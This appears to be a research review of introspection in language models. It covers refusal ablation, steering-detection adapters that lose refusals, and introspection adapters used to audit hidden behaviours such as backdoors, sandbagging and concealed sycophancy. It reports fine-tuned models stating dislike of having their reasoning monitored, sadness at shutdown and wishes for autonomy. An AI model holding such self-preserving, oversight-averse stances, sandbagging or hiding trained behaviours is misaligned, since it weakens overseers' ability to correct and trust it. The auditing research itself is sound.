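Emotive training produced more "yes" answers on injection trials, but false positives also rose sharply. It may have taught the models to sound as if they had noticed something, whether or not they had. Training models to hedge had no effect. This is some evidence against the idea that anything that weakens a model's denials will raise detection, although a model can learn to sound tentative without becoming less sure internally.

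SFT on the same data did not reproduce the gain, and it often led models to report thoughts indiscriminately. Related experiments on OLMo's SFT version suggest this is because the contrast between the two answers matters more than staying close to the original model. When SFT included a penalty for drifting from the original model, the detection rate was still 15.6 points below the false positive rate. With DPO, the detection rate was 12.8 points above the false positive rate, even without a reference to the original model.

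Like ablation, the adapters may only have made the models more likely to answer "yes", not better at telling injection trials from control trials.

### Denial and refusal can come apart

This experiment strengthens the case that denial of inner states, rather than refusal of harmful requests itself, suppresses models' reports. The researchers designed the affirming pairs to counter only these denials. Detection rose when the training changed what a model says about itself, and the style controls did not produce the same improvement.

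Ablation may work differently. This could be tested by ablating the refusal direction in a model that already has an affirming adapter. If both methods remove the same denial, ablation should add little to the adapter's effect. If the gains from the two methods add up, ablation probably does something else too, such as making the model more agreeable.

Kim and colleagues' results for individual models show how differently ablation can affect refusal and denial. Their average for three small models does not show the large differences between them. The table gives each model's rating of its own consciousness from 0 to 10, before and after ablation, and the share of harmful requests it did not refuse.

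| Model | Own consciousness, before → after | Requests not refused (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.34 → 6.29 | 5 → 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.88 → 7.56 | 8 → 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 → 0.15 | 4 → 95 |

Gemma 2 9B almost completely stopped refusing requests but still denied being conscious or sentient, being a person, or having a soul. However, its rating of itself as an agent rose from 0.05 to 3.37. In this model, most of the denial does not depend on the refusal direction.

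In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, ablation removed both refusals and denials of internal states. The prompts that Kim and colleagues used to find the refusal direction do not explain this, because 253 of the 260 harmful requests had no anthropomorphic content. Denial therefore seems more closely tied to refusal in some models than in others, so an auditor can't assume that ablation will remove denials.

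Kim and colleagues also changed the denials directly by adding a steering vector for claims of consciousness, which raised Gemma 2 9B's rating of its own consciousness to 5.98. They had chosen the vector's layer and strength partly for their effect on such ratings, so the size of the rise is not very informative. But the rise confirms that changing something other than the model's refusals can lead it to claim consciousness.

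### New preferences in models that claim to be conscious

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* does not report testing whether the models with affirming adapters still refuse harmful requests, so it is unknown whether this training does the most basic kind of harm to safety.

Training a model to affirm inner states may also change what it says it wants. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models were GPT-4.1, from OpenAI, and two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, summarise the preferences that the fine-tuned models expressed:

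- They disliked having their reasoning monitored.
- They were sad about being shut down.
- They wanted persistent memory and more autonomy.
- They claimed that they deserved moral consideration.

None of these views appeared explicitly in the training text. The shift was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in the two open models. In their summary, Ishikawa and colleagues describe which preferences emerged but give no rates.

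The models can't simply have copied these views, because the training text didn't contain them. They may instead have adopted a familiar character. Šekrst notes that pretraining data is full of anthropomorphism, and fiction often features a machine that says it is conscious and fears being switched off. If so, training a model to make one of the character's claims also leads it to make the others, which could happen whether or not the model has any experiences.

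Dislike of monitoring is the most worrying of the stated preferences for overseers, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to supervise it. Chua and colleagues found that the models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks, so the stated preferences did not amount to general resistance. They still matter in an audit, because if a model reports resenting oversight after an auditor attaches an affirming adapter, the answer may come from the adapter rather than from any tendency in the original model.

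It is also unclear whether the gain in detection comes with this drawback. Chua and colleagues trained on text containing the claims, whereas the Gemma researchers needed contrasting pairs and found that imitation did not work. Asking the five models with affirming adapters about monitoring, shutdown and autonomy could settle this.

*When Personas Become Self-Relevant* suggests that developers can reduce self-preservation separately. Using DPO to train a model towards "functional detachment" reduced self-preserving responses across 43 prompts that threatened the model, and training against self-preservation in general reduced them further. Developers might therefore combine affirming pairs with pairs that discourage self-preservation, although the study did not test this.

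### Effects on truthfulness and bias

Ishikawa and colleagues looked for wider side effects in five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training favours those with the highest scores. The original version of each model scored the answers, giving higher scores to those that expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness. The 100 questions included "Do you fear death?" and "Do you want to continue existing?", so the training rewarded self-preservation directly. The experiment therefore can't show whether self-preservation would emerge without being rewarded directly, as it did for Chua and colleagues.

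For comparison, Ishikawa and colleagues trained copies with the reward reversed, which made the copies more machine-like. They repeated each kind of training five times per model. The table gives the affirming version's score minus the reversed version's.

| Test | Difference across the five models (points) |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness on common misconceptions | −1.9 to −0.5 |
| Bias questions whose answer is not in the text | −3.6 to −0.4 |
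| Bias questions whose answer is in the text | 0.0 to +1.5 |
| Correct answers, mostly after a user states an opinion | +0.2 to +1.6 |

These differences are small, but the first two were negative in every model. The second matters most for self-reports. When the text does not contain the answer, the model should say that it can't tell, but the affirming versions were more likely to guess. A control trial requires similar restraint, because the model has no injected thought to report.

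The design compares a model trained to affirm with one trained to deny, so a gap of 1.9 points does not show whether one became less truthful or the other became more so. Ishikawa and colleagues chose this comparison to cancel out the drop in scores that extra training of any kind tends to cause. They did not test refusals.

### Affirmations of unknown truth

Nobody knows whether the affirmations in these datasets are true. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* argues that the denials are more dangerous than the affirmations, because a model taught to misrepresent its own states can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else. In its 4,595 conversations, models that began by denying any preferences later denied inner experience 52 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 16 percent for models that engaged with the first question.

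The injection results give this argument some support, since training against denials improved a report that experimenters can check. But by the same reasoning, if a model has no feelings, training it to claim them also teaches it to misrepresent itself. Šekrst distrusts both trained denials and trained affirmations, but does not distrust every self-report.

The affirmations often seem to draw on something other than access to the model's own states. Asked whether it was anxious that its existence would end, one of Ishikawa and colleagues' models said yes and explained that awareness of mortality is "a fundamental part of being human". Models in the same family identify themselves as AI when asked, so the explanation looks borrowed from human writing.

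The other comes from Kim and colleagues' steered models, which, like the ablated ones, became more inclined to attribute minds to things in general. They rated their own minds at 7.04 out of 10 on average, but they also rated chatbots in general at 6.95 and technology, such as cars and television sets, at 6.82.

The functional-counterpart pairs avoid part of this problem. Researchers can investigate whether some process in a model plays the role that surprise plays in people, for instance by checking what triggers it and what it changes, but they have no comparable test for whether the model feels surprised. In the injection trials, training on the functional claim improved detection at least as consistently as training on the stronger one, so a developer who only wants better reports has little reason to train a model to say it has feelings.

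## Training an adapter to detect steering, and the refusals it loses

The affirming adapters raised detection even though their training contained no injections. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained adapters directly on injections in seven models. The Gemma researchers also trained their bias vector on injections, but these adapters had far more trainable parameters. The best model detected 95.5 percent of injections of new concepts. It also complied with 23 percent of harmful requests, up from 1 percent.

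### How they trained the adapters

The seven chat models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each received a rank-32 adapter on seven matrices in every layer, four in the attention block and three in the MLP. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the adapter has about 268 million trained parameters, some 50,000 times as many as the bias vector.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa made steering vectors for 500 training concepts with the usual subtraction. They injected each vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers. The injection had stopped by the time the model named the concept, so continued steering can't explain a correct name, though it could in most of the earlier experiments.

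The training trials came in four kinds:

- In 50 percent, a concept was present in the activations and the model had to name it.
- In 25 percent, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. If the prompt mentioned joy and the vector stood for fear, the right answer was fear.
- In 12.5 percent, the vector was random noise of the same length as a concept vector, and the right answer was that there was no injection.
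- In 12.5 percent, there was no vector at all.

The researchers varied the wording of the questions and answers and used strengths from 0.5 to 16. To preserve the models' general abilities, they mixed the 6,828 detection examples with an equal number of ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset.

### Detection in seven models

The table gives the results on 121 concepts that were not in the training set.

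| Model | Detection before training (%) | Detection after (%) | Right concept named after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8 | 94.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 |

No trained model gave a false positive on clean trials. Model size does not predict success well, since Gemma 2 9B did better than a Llama model almost eight times as large. Gemma 2 9B detected 95 percent of concrete nouns, 93.3 percent of abstract nouns such as "justice", and 91.5 percent of words from 13 languages other than English.

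The low scores may partly reflect the test settings. Llama 3 8B scored 43.3 percent in the main test, but detected 88 percent of injections at the same depth in a separate comparison of injection depths. DeepSeek 7B also did much better in the first version of the paper, from November 2025, detecting 95 percent of 20 new concepts and naming 85 percent. That version used stronger injections (at least 40 on its own scale) and only simple nouns such as "volcano".

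The zero false positive rate is similarly uncertain. The first version found no false positives in 60 clean trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6 percent. In the later version, a test of different injection positions found a 5 percent false positive rate for Gemma 2 9B at the standard position and layer.

### Why the skill transfers only to similar vectors

Fonseca Rivera and Africa expected detection to be learnable because a simple calculation can do it. Activations vary from prompt to prompt, by more along some directions than others. Let Σ be the covariance matrix that describes this variation. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best detector for a known vector v injected at strength α has a signal-to-noise ratio of

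SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Suppose v has length 2 and the activations along its direction normally have a standard deviation of 1. At strength 1, the ratio is 2. If the standard deviation were 4, the ratio would be 0.5, and v would need strength 4 to be equally noticeable.

As the formula implies, detection rose steeply with steering strength. Gemma 2 9B detected almost nothing below strength 1 and more than 90 percent at strength 2. The formula also implies that a detector tuned to one direction should miss a vector of the same length that points in another. To test this, the researchers used other statistical methods to make new concept vectors, scaled them to the original length, and measured the cosine between each one and the original.

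| Method of making the vector | Cosine with the original | Detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original subtraction | 1.00 | 89 |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96 |
| Difference of cluster centres | 0.91 | 96 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91 |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 89 |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64 |
| Principal component | 0.29 | 1 |
| Independent component | 0.29 | 3 |
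| Linear discriminant | 0.24 | 9 |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0 |

Vectors close to the original were nearly always detectable, and distant ones almost never were. The researchers report a correlation above 0.9 between detection and cosine similarity to the original, but it comes mainly from the gap between these two groups. No method produced a cosine similarity between 0.29 and 0.70, so the table doesn't show where detection starts to fail.

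A rough calculation, not in the paper, suggests why the dissimilar vectors fail. A vector with a cosine of 0.29, injected at strength 4, has the same component along the original direction as the original vector at strength 1.15, which is near the bottom of Gemma's steep rise. With a cosine of 0.80, the equivalent strength is 3.2, well above it. If this is the whole explanation, the dissimilar vectors should become detectable at higher strengths, which would be easy to test.

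Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to recognise particular directions and did not acquire a general sense of anomaly. This describes the trained model fairly, but the result is partly due to the training. The noise trials taught the model to answer "no" to meaningless disturbances, which would have suppressed any general sense of anomaly it had.

Unmodified models also tend to miss random vectors. When Zou and colleagues replaced concept vectors with random ones of the same length in their ten-position task, their three models named the right position less often than chance. The adapter's training therefore isn't the only cause of this insensitivity to noise. But models can respond to other irregularities. Singh and colleagues found that models mistook an odd prompt for an injection. The adapter controls don't test for this mistake, because the researchers injected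 a concept whenever the prompt suggested one.

For an auditor, this means that a trained model's "no" rules out only vectors similar to those it was trained on, while an unusual state that arises on its own may point in any direction. Some safety tests also steer a model on the assumption that it can't detect the steering. A developer can train a model to detect the common kinds of steering vector, although testers could still use dissimilar ones.

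### A redirected signal

To trace how the trained Gemma 2 9B turns an injection into a report, the researchers compared its activations at each layer with and without an injection. They also computed a shared "detection direction" from training concepts at the last layer. For 18 new concepts, the differences in activations had a cosine with this direction of about 0.2 at the injection layer and about 0.75 at the last layer, so different concepts end up producing much the same signal.

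The researchers predicted the final signal from the injected vector v with a simple formula, Av + b, where A is a fitted matrix and b is a fitted vector. When they skipped the intervening layers and added the predicted signal directly at the last layer, the probability of a detection report was 0.503, compared with 0.502 after an ordinary injection. Adding the raw concept vector at the last layer gave 0.326, and adding noise gave 0.309.

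The original model transforms injected vectors in a similarly predictable way, but its version of the signal does not trigger a report in the trained model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that training redirected an existing pathway rather than building a new one. The adapter's gain is therefore partly elicitation, because the original model already carried the information forward. The link from that information to a report seems to be new, or at least much stronger. The process also looks more gradual than the gate circuit in Gemma 3 27B, and disabling the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed detection by less than 3 percent.

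### Trading detection for capability

Training damaged the models' general abilities, even though it included ordinary instruction data. The Qwen models lost less than Gemma 2 9B, which lost the most. Gemma's accuracy fell from 73.9 to 51.1 percent on MMLU and from 82.8 to 13.0 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

An engineer can recover some of this loss without retraining by multiplying the adapter's term BA by a number s between 0 and 1. The table shows the effect on Gemma 2 9B.

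| Scale s | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | Detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (full adapter) | 13.0 | 51.1 | 95 |
| 0.9 | 33.2 | 58.0 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 43 |
| 0.0 (original model) | 82.8 | 73.9 | 0 |

Reducing s from 1.0 to 0.9 recovers 20.2 points on GSM8K without lowering detection. Reducing it from 0.9 to 0.7 recovers another 33.3 points but lowers detection by 23 points, or about 0.7 points for each GSM8K point recovered. Reducing it from 0.7 to 0.5 recovers another 11.6 points but lowers detection by 34, or about 2.9 points for each GSM8K point recovered.

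Fonseca Rivera and Africa consider 0.9 a favourable setting. But at 0.9 the model still solves only a third of the maths problems, so 0.7 would be better for a model that also has to do ordinary work. An auditor could instead use 0.9 for the questions about injections and detach the adapter for everything else.

The table leaves out false positives and refusals, so we can't tell whether the perfect score at 0.9 came with more false positives, or whether a weaker adapter would restore the lost refusals.

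### Detecting steering without resisting it

The researchers tested whether a model that detects steering also corrects for it. They chose 150 factual questions from PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities, and steered five models towards one wrong answer to each. The table shows how often the models gave that answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Change (points) | Original (%) | With the adapter (%) |
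|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +25.4 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +13.6 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | +12.6 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | +9.6 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +4.3 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

All five models became easier to steer after training. Part of the change comes from how the test counts answers. Strong steering makes the original models incoherent, and an incoherent answer does not count as the intended wrong one. At the highest strength, 55 percent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer more often. Comparing only coherent answers would show how much of the increase is real.

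The increase also isn't closely related to the detection rate. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 85.5 percent of injections and changed least, while Llama 3 8B detected half as many and changed more than twice as much. Gemma 2 9B changed most and also had the largest loss of general ability, so damage from training is a more plausible cause than detection.

Models sometimes resist steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that Llama 3.3 70B explicitly interrupted itself and returned to the topic in 3.8 percent of trials while the steering continued. Fine-tuning on examples of self-correction made this more common. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models to report an injection, not to correct for it, so the models' lack of resistance is not very surprising.

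### Compliance with harmful requests

The researchers tested refusals only in Qwen 2.5 32B, using 100 plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. Without steering, the original model complied with 1 request and the trained model with 23. The gap persisted when the researchers steered both models towards compliance. With 100 requests, the trained model's true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 32 percent, so chance can't explain the rise.

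The scoring leaves more doubt, because Fonseca Rivera and Africa classified the answers by matching patterns in the text. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes the usual form of this method on AdvBench, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and counts everything else as a successful attack. Under that rule, a reply of "No anomalies detected" to a harmful request would count as compliance. The adapter was trained on such sentences thousands of times, so some of the 23 answers may have been off-topic and harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* also uses a judge model to rate how harmful each answer is, which would settle the question here.

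### Why did the adapter cost more refusals than the bias vector?

Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute the loss of refusals to fine-tuning in general. Earlier work had found that even light fine-tuning can reduce refusals. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the Gemma researchers instead connect the loss to a tension between introspection and refusal in many current models.

The results for the bias vector are evidence against the second explanation. The vector raised detection by 74.7 points, but full compliance with jailbreak prompts rose by only 2.4 points. If better detection by itself made a model refuse less, compliance should have risen more.

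The fine-tuning explanation has some direct support. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training LoRA adapters on GSM8K, which has nothing to do with harm or introspection, substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless LoRA training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82 to 95 percent. When 5 percent of the training examples were harmful questions with harmful answers, the same method left refusal rates of 4 to 6 percent. The content of the training data can thus greatly affect refusal even when the type of adapter stays the same.

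Unless jailbreak prompts respond quite differently from plain requests, the bias vector had a smaller effect than the adapter, even allowing for the few refusals its test left to lose. Comparing odds adjusts for that difference. The adapter raised the odds of compliance about 30-fold, from 1 to 99 to 23 to 77. The same shift would have raised Gemma's full compliance from 40.2 percent to about 95 percent. Because the original Qwen model complied only once, the true factor could be as low as 4, which would still have raised Gemma's full compliance to about 72 percent. The measured figure was 42.6 percent.

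That still doesn't make adapter size the cause, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

| | Steering adapter | Bias vector |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested for refusals | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Numbers trained | About 268 million, in every layer | 5,376, at one layer |
| Examples about injections | 6,828 | 8,000 |
| Ordinary instruction examples | 6,828 | None |
| Passes through the data | 4 | 1 |
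| Harmful prompts | 100 plain requests | 500 jailbreak prompts |
| Scoring | Text patterns | Judge with a grade for partial compliance |

The ordinary instruction examples are an especially plausible cause of the lost refusals. The researchers added them to protect the model's abilities, but they came from Alpaca, which consists mostly of requests followed by helpful answers. Half of the adapter's training therefore rewarded doing what the user asked, with few refusals to balance it. The bias vector was not trained on such examples.

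There is little evidence on the effect of adapter size itself. *SPQR* (2025) varied the rank of LoRA adapters in text-to-image models and found that higher ranks were associated with a greater loss of safety. It compared only ranks 4, 8 and 16, and an image generator's safeguards may not work like a chat model's refusals. Xiong and colleagues also showed with steering vectors that a small size does not guarantee safety.

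Three more training runs on Qwen 2.5 32B would distinguish the main possible explanations for the lost refusals. An adapter trained only on the Alpaca examples would show how many refusals the model loses from training on ordinary data. An adapter trained only on the detection examples would show how many it loses from learning the task, and a bias vector trained on those same examples would show how much of that loss depends on the adapter's size. All three runs would need the same harmful requests and the same judge.

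## Introspection adapters that make fine-tuned models describe what they learned

The steering adapters report concepts that a researcher has just injected, but auditors more often need to know what a model learned from fine-tuning. Researchers have also trained adapters for this. They fine-tune many copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, and train one shared adapter until every copy describes its own behaviour correctly.

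### Diff Interpretation Tuning

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach as Diff Interpretation Tuning. The "diff" is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights.

For their main test they made 4,760 copies, each trained to bring up one topic, such as American basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100, asking every copy, "What topic were you trained on?" A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the actual topic.

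Copies of Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 on average with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Another method, in which a stronger model guessed the topic from each copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions, scored only 1.38. That method does about as well as the adapter when every question includes the secret code, but an auditor would not have the code. The adapter also scored 4.66 on copies whose trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger it was not trained on.

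In a second test, each copy had learned from 100 stories about one invented news event, and the adapter had to produce the headline. The adapter scored 4.22, compared with 1.00 for the plain question.

However, each adapter worked only on the kind of change it had learned from. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news copies, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic copies, hardly better than no adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of their training data. The failure to generalize is a serious limitation for an auditor, who doesn't know in advance what kind of change to look for.

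The method also failed to recover triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name part of the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 of 100 right in each of five models. They suggest that this task may be inherently harder, and compare it to a program that checks a password against a scrambled version of it. Someone reading the program can see what it does when the password is right, but can't work out the password.

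### One adapter for many kinds of behaviour

Shenoy and colleagues extended the method to larger models and far more varied behaviours, and added a DPO stage. They consider model size the most important of these changes. Most of their main experiments use Llama 3.3 70B.

They fine-tuned copies in eight categories:

| Category | Copies | Example of a behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
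| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors, but only when asked to fix spelling |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, often alongside harmless quirks |
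| Sandbaggers | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only when given a password |

The spelling backdoor shows how training works:

1. The researchers collect 1,500 to 2,000 examples in which a user asks for a spelling correction and the answer adds mistakes. They mix in 1,000 examples with other triggers and normal answers, so that the copy learns to react only to its own trigger.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples and then freeze it.
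3. They attach the shared adapter and ask a general question, such as whether the model has unusual characteristics that it displays only for certain types of prompts.
4. They adjust the adapter to make the right answer more probable: "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."
5. They move the same adapter to other copies, whose right answers are different, and repeat.

If M is the original model, Δᵢ the change that implants behaviour i, and A the shared adapter, training minimises

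loss(A) = − average of log p(y | x), computed with the model M + Δᵢ + A

Here x is a question, y is the correct description of behaviour i, and the average runs over all copies and questions. The log-probability of a description is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If y has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the loss for that example is 6.9. Raising each probability to 0.9 cuts it to 1.1.

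Only A changes during training. A is the same for every copy, and the general questions don't identify the behaviour, so only Δᵢ can indicate which description is right. Shenoy and colleagues also removed some shortcuts from the data used to train the copies. For example, where a copy was trained to follow a heuristic, they rewrote the answers to apply the heuristic without stating it.

The adapter could also take a shortcut that is harder to remove, learning to recognise each training copy and recall its description instead of learning a general way to turn a behaviour into words. *WaXup* (2026) retrained a Qwen3-14B adapter on 520 of the copies that Shenoy and colleagues had released, and found that it had memorised them after only 300 steps, when training had used each copy about 18 times. Results on the training copies are therefore uninformative, and the important tests use models that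 differ from them.

### Refining the reports with DPO

Shenoy and colleagues used 90 percent of the behaviours for SFT and reserved the rest for DPO. They attached the partly trained adapter to the model copies with the reserved behaviours, collected its reports, and had a judge model score each report from 1 to 10 on how well it matched the true behaviour. To these reports they added the true description, with a score of 10, and descriptions of unrelated behaviours, with a score of 1. In each DPO pair, the preferred description scored at least 7 and the rejected one at least 2 points lower.

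In a preference pair for the spelling backdoor, the preferred answer might be "I add mistakes when I correct text" and the rejected answer "I play down fire risks". Training on this pair teaches the adapter to avoid a specific wrong description.

Adding DPO raised the verbalization rate both on new behaviours from the training categories and on unfamiliar models. Shenoy and colleagues think it works by suppressing invented behaviours. Their comparison doesn't test this, because the verbalization rate counts only correct reports. They also mention that DPO might help by replacing SFT that was no longer useful. In a separate experiment without DPO, an adapter trained on 40 percent of the behaviours did as well on unfamiliar models as one trained on all the behaviours.

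### AuditBench

The main test uses *AuditBench*, a public benchmark in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents that describe the model as behaving that way. They then trained each model not to confess, using either SFT or KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad answers instead of pairs. The 14 behaviours, two implanting methods and two kinds of training against confession make 56 models.

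Sheshadri and colleagues report that training against confession with KTO reduced how often models confessed, from about 51 percent of answers to about 2 percent for models trained on documents, and from about 9 percent to about 1 percent for models trained on conversations.

An investigator agent, itself a language model, audits each of the 56 models. It can chat with the model and use one extra tool, then makes up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. The agent audits every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

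The agent succeeded in 59 percent of audits with the introspection adapter and 53 percent with the next-best tool. The best white-box tool, meaning one that uses the model's internals, was an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. With it, the agent succeeded in 44 percent of audits.

The adapter's lead over the next-best tool may be smaller than six points. The AuditBench paper now gives 58.0 percent for a tool called scaffolded text completion, in which a helper model writes many openings and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside the chat format. If the two experiments are comparable, the adapter leads by only one point. With 896 audits per tool, chance variation between audits gives the difference a standard error of up to about 2.3 points, so chance could easily explain a one-point lead but would be unlikely to explain a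 six-point lead. The adapter's lead over chat alone is much larger, since the agent succeeded in only 35.5 percent of audits without an extra tool.

Results also vary widely among the 56 models, which the averages don't show. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits of models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool in the AuditBench paper beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Any gain from the adapter on those models would matter more than its lead in the overall average.

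The scoring is also lenient about false reports, because nine wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score if the tenth is right. A human auditor would have to investigate all ten. Shenoy and colleagues' other summary figure, that the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, also doesn't count wrong descriptions.

### Harder targets

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on three groups of models from earlier research on auditing.

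The reward-model sycophant is a single model with 52 learned behaviours that all serve one goal, which is to get high scores from a reward model, the model that rates answers during training. The sycophant's makers also trained it to conceal this. Across 100 questions, it reported 2 of the 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. It had learned one of the 16 by generalising, without direct training.

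The model never stated its goal. None of the models used to train the adapter had dozens of behaviours serving one purpose, and the adapter had learned to report one behaviour at a time. An auditor might infer the goal from the 16 behaviours, but would have to do so unaided.

The second group consists of nine models that researchers had covertly fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests while behaving normally in ordinary use. The share of correct reports ranged from 7 to 28 percent across the models. Shenoy and colleagues used a summarising model to condense 100 reports into five predictions, and did this five times for each model. At least one of the five predictions was right in 57.8 percent of the 45 runs, and 7 of the 9 models had at least one such run. The reports described the missing refusals but never the hidden condition that switched them off. Goel and colleagues' adapter similarly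 failed to recover triggers.

One set of predictions that Shenoy and colleagues print shows how much sorting an auditor would have to do. The top prediction was that the model plays down medical emergencies, a false claim that the adapter often produces. The correct prediction, that the model complies uncritically, came second. Another was that the model refuses some requests inconsistently. We also don't know, without the same test on ordinary models, how often "complies uncritically" would appear among five predictions for a model that refuses normally.

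The last group tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than one can. The UK AI Security Institute had made two sandbagging models for an exercise in which none of ten detection methods reliably identified them. With the adapter, 33.0 percent of these models' answers included a claim of some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 percent for AuditBench models, which don't sandbag.

That is a weak signal, with a d′ of only about 0.6 for a single answer. The details were also mostly wrong. A typical answer named a subject and a missing password, as in the adapter's training examples, but neither matched the real behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the two models might share some unrelated feature with the training sandbaggers, such as a response style, and they had no benign Llama 70B model to use as a control. With only two sandbagging models, the result justifies further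 investigation but doesn't show that the adapter detects sandbagging.

### Behaviours that were there from the start

All these models acquired their behaviours through further training of the original model. A developer may also want to know about problems in the original. Shenoy and colleagues simulated such problems by using two AuditBench models as starting points and training a fresh adapter for each in the usual way. Every copy used in training then had its starting model's AuditBench behaviour, but no training answer mentioned that behaviour.

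With the adapters, the two starting models still reported the behaviour in 8 and 10 percent of answers. When the models acquired the behaviour only after the adapter's training, the rates were 22 and 26 percent. Without an adapter, the rates were zero. This is encouraging, because training had repeatedly rewarded the adapter for describing something else in models that had the behaviour. But the rates are low, and two behaviours are too few to show how general the effect is.

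### Model size and variety of training

Larger models gained more from the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on the same five categories of behaviour for three sizes of Qwen3. On new behaviours from those categories, the verbalization rate rose from 37.7 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10 percent at every size, so a higher baseline in larger models does not explain the increase.

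More varied training also helped, but mainly with new behaviours from the categories used in training. On Qwen3-14B, training on seven categories instead of one raised the rate for these behaviours from 20.5 to 64.4 percent. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9 percent with one category to 10.0 percent with five, then levelled off.

The choice of categories can matter as much as their number. For Llama 70B, including the benign roleplay copies lowered the average verbalization rate on some AuditBench models from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour. If so, removing those copies may have raised the rate partly by making the adapter report harmful behaviour more often, even where there was none. Ablation raises the same ambiguity, which a rate that counts only correct reports can't resolve.

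The number of training copies may also limit performance on unfamiliar models. *WaXup* creates more copies with little compute by averaging the weights of existing ones. The extra copies raised the success rate by only 0.36 percentage points on Qwen3-14B models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and were then trained with KTO not to confess it. This was a 4.4 percent relative increase, which implies that the rate was low both before and after, at about 8 percent.

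### Reports of behaviours that don't exist

Shenoy and colleagues name false reports as a main limitation. When a model has none of the behaviours used to train the adapter, the adapter still tends to produce a description from its training set. This problem is especially marked on the original model, before any fine-tuning. They don't give a false positive rate, so nobody can calculate how often the adapter's reports are right.

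The training method makes this problem likely. Every copy had an implanted behaviour, and Shenoy and colleagues note that they never trained the adapter on the original model. The training data therefore included no examples in which the right answer was that there was nothing to report. By contrast, half of the examples used to train Gemma's bias vector were control trials with "no" as the answer.

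DPO may make this worse. The judge's instructions give a score of 3 or 4 to statements that would be true of any assistant, such as "I try to be helpful". A preferred report needs at least 7, so a bland answer could appear in a pair only as the rejected one. The adapter has therefore learned to avoid bland answers, which is appropriate for a model with a hidden behaviour but not for a model without one, where the bland answer is accurate.

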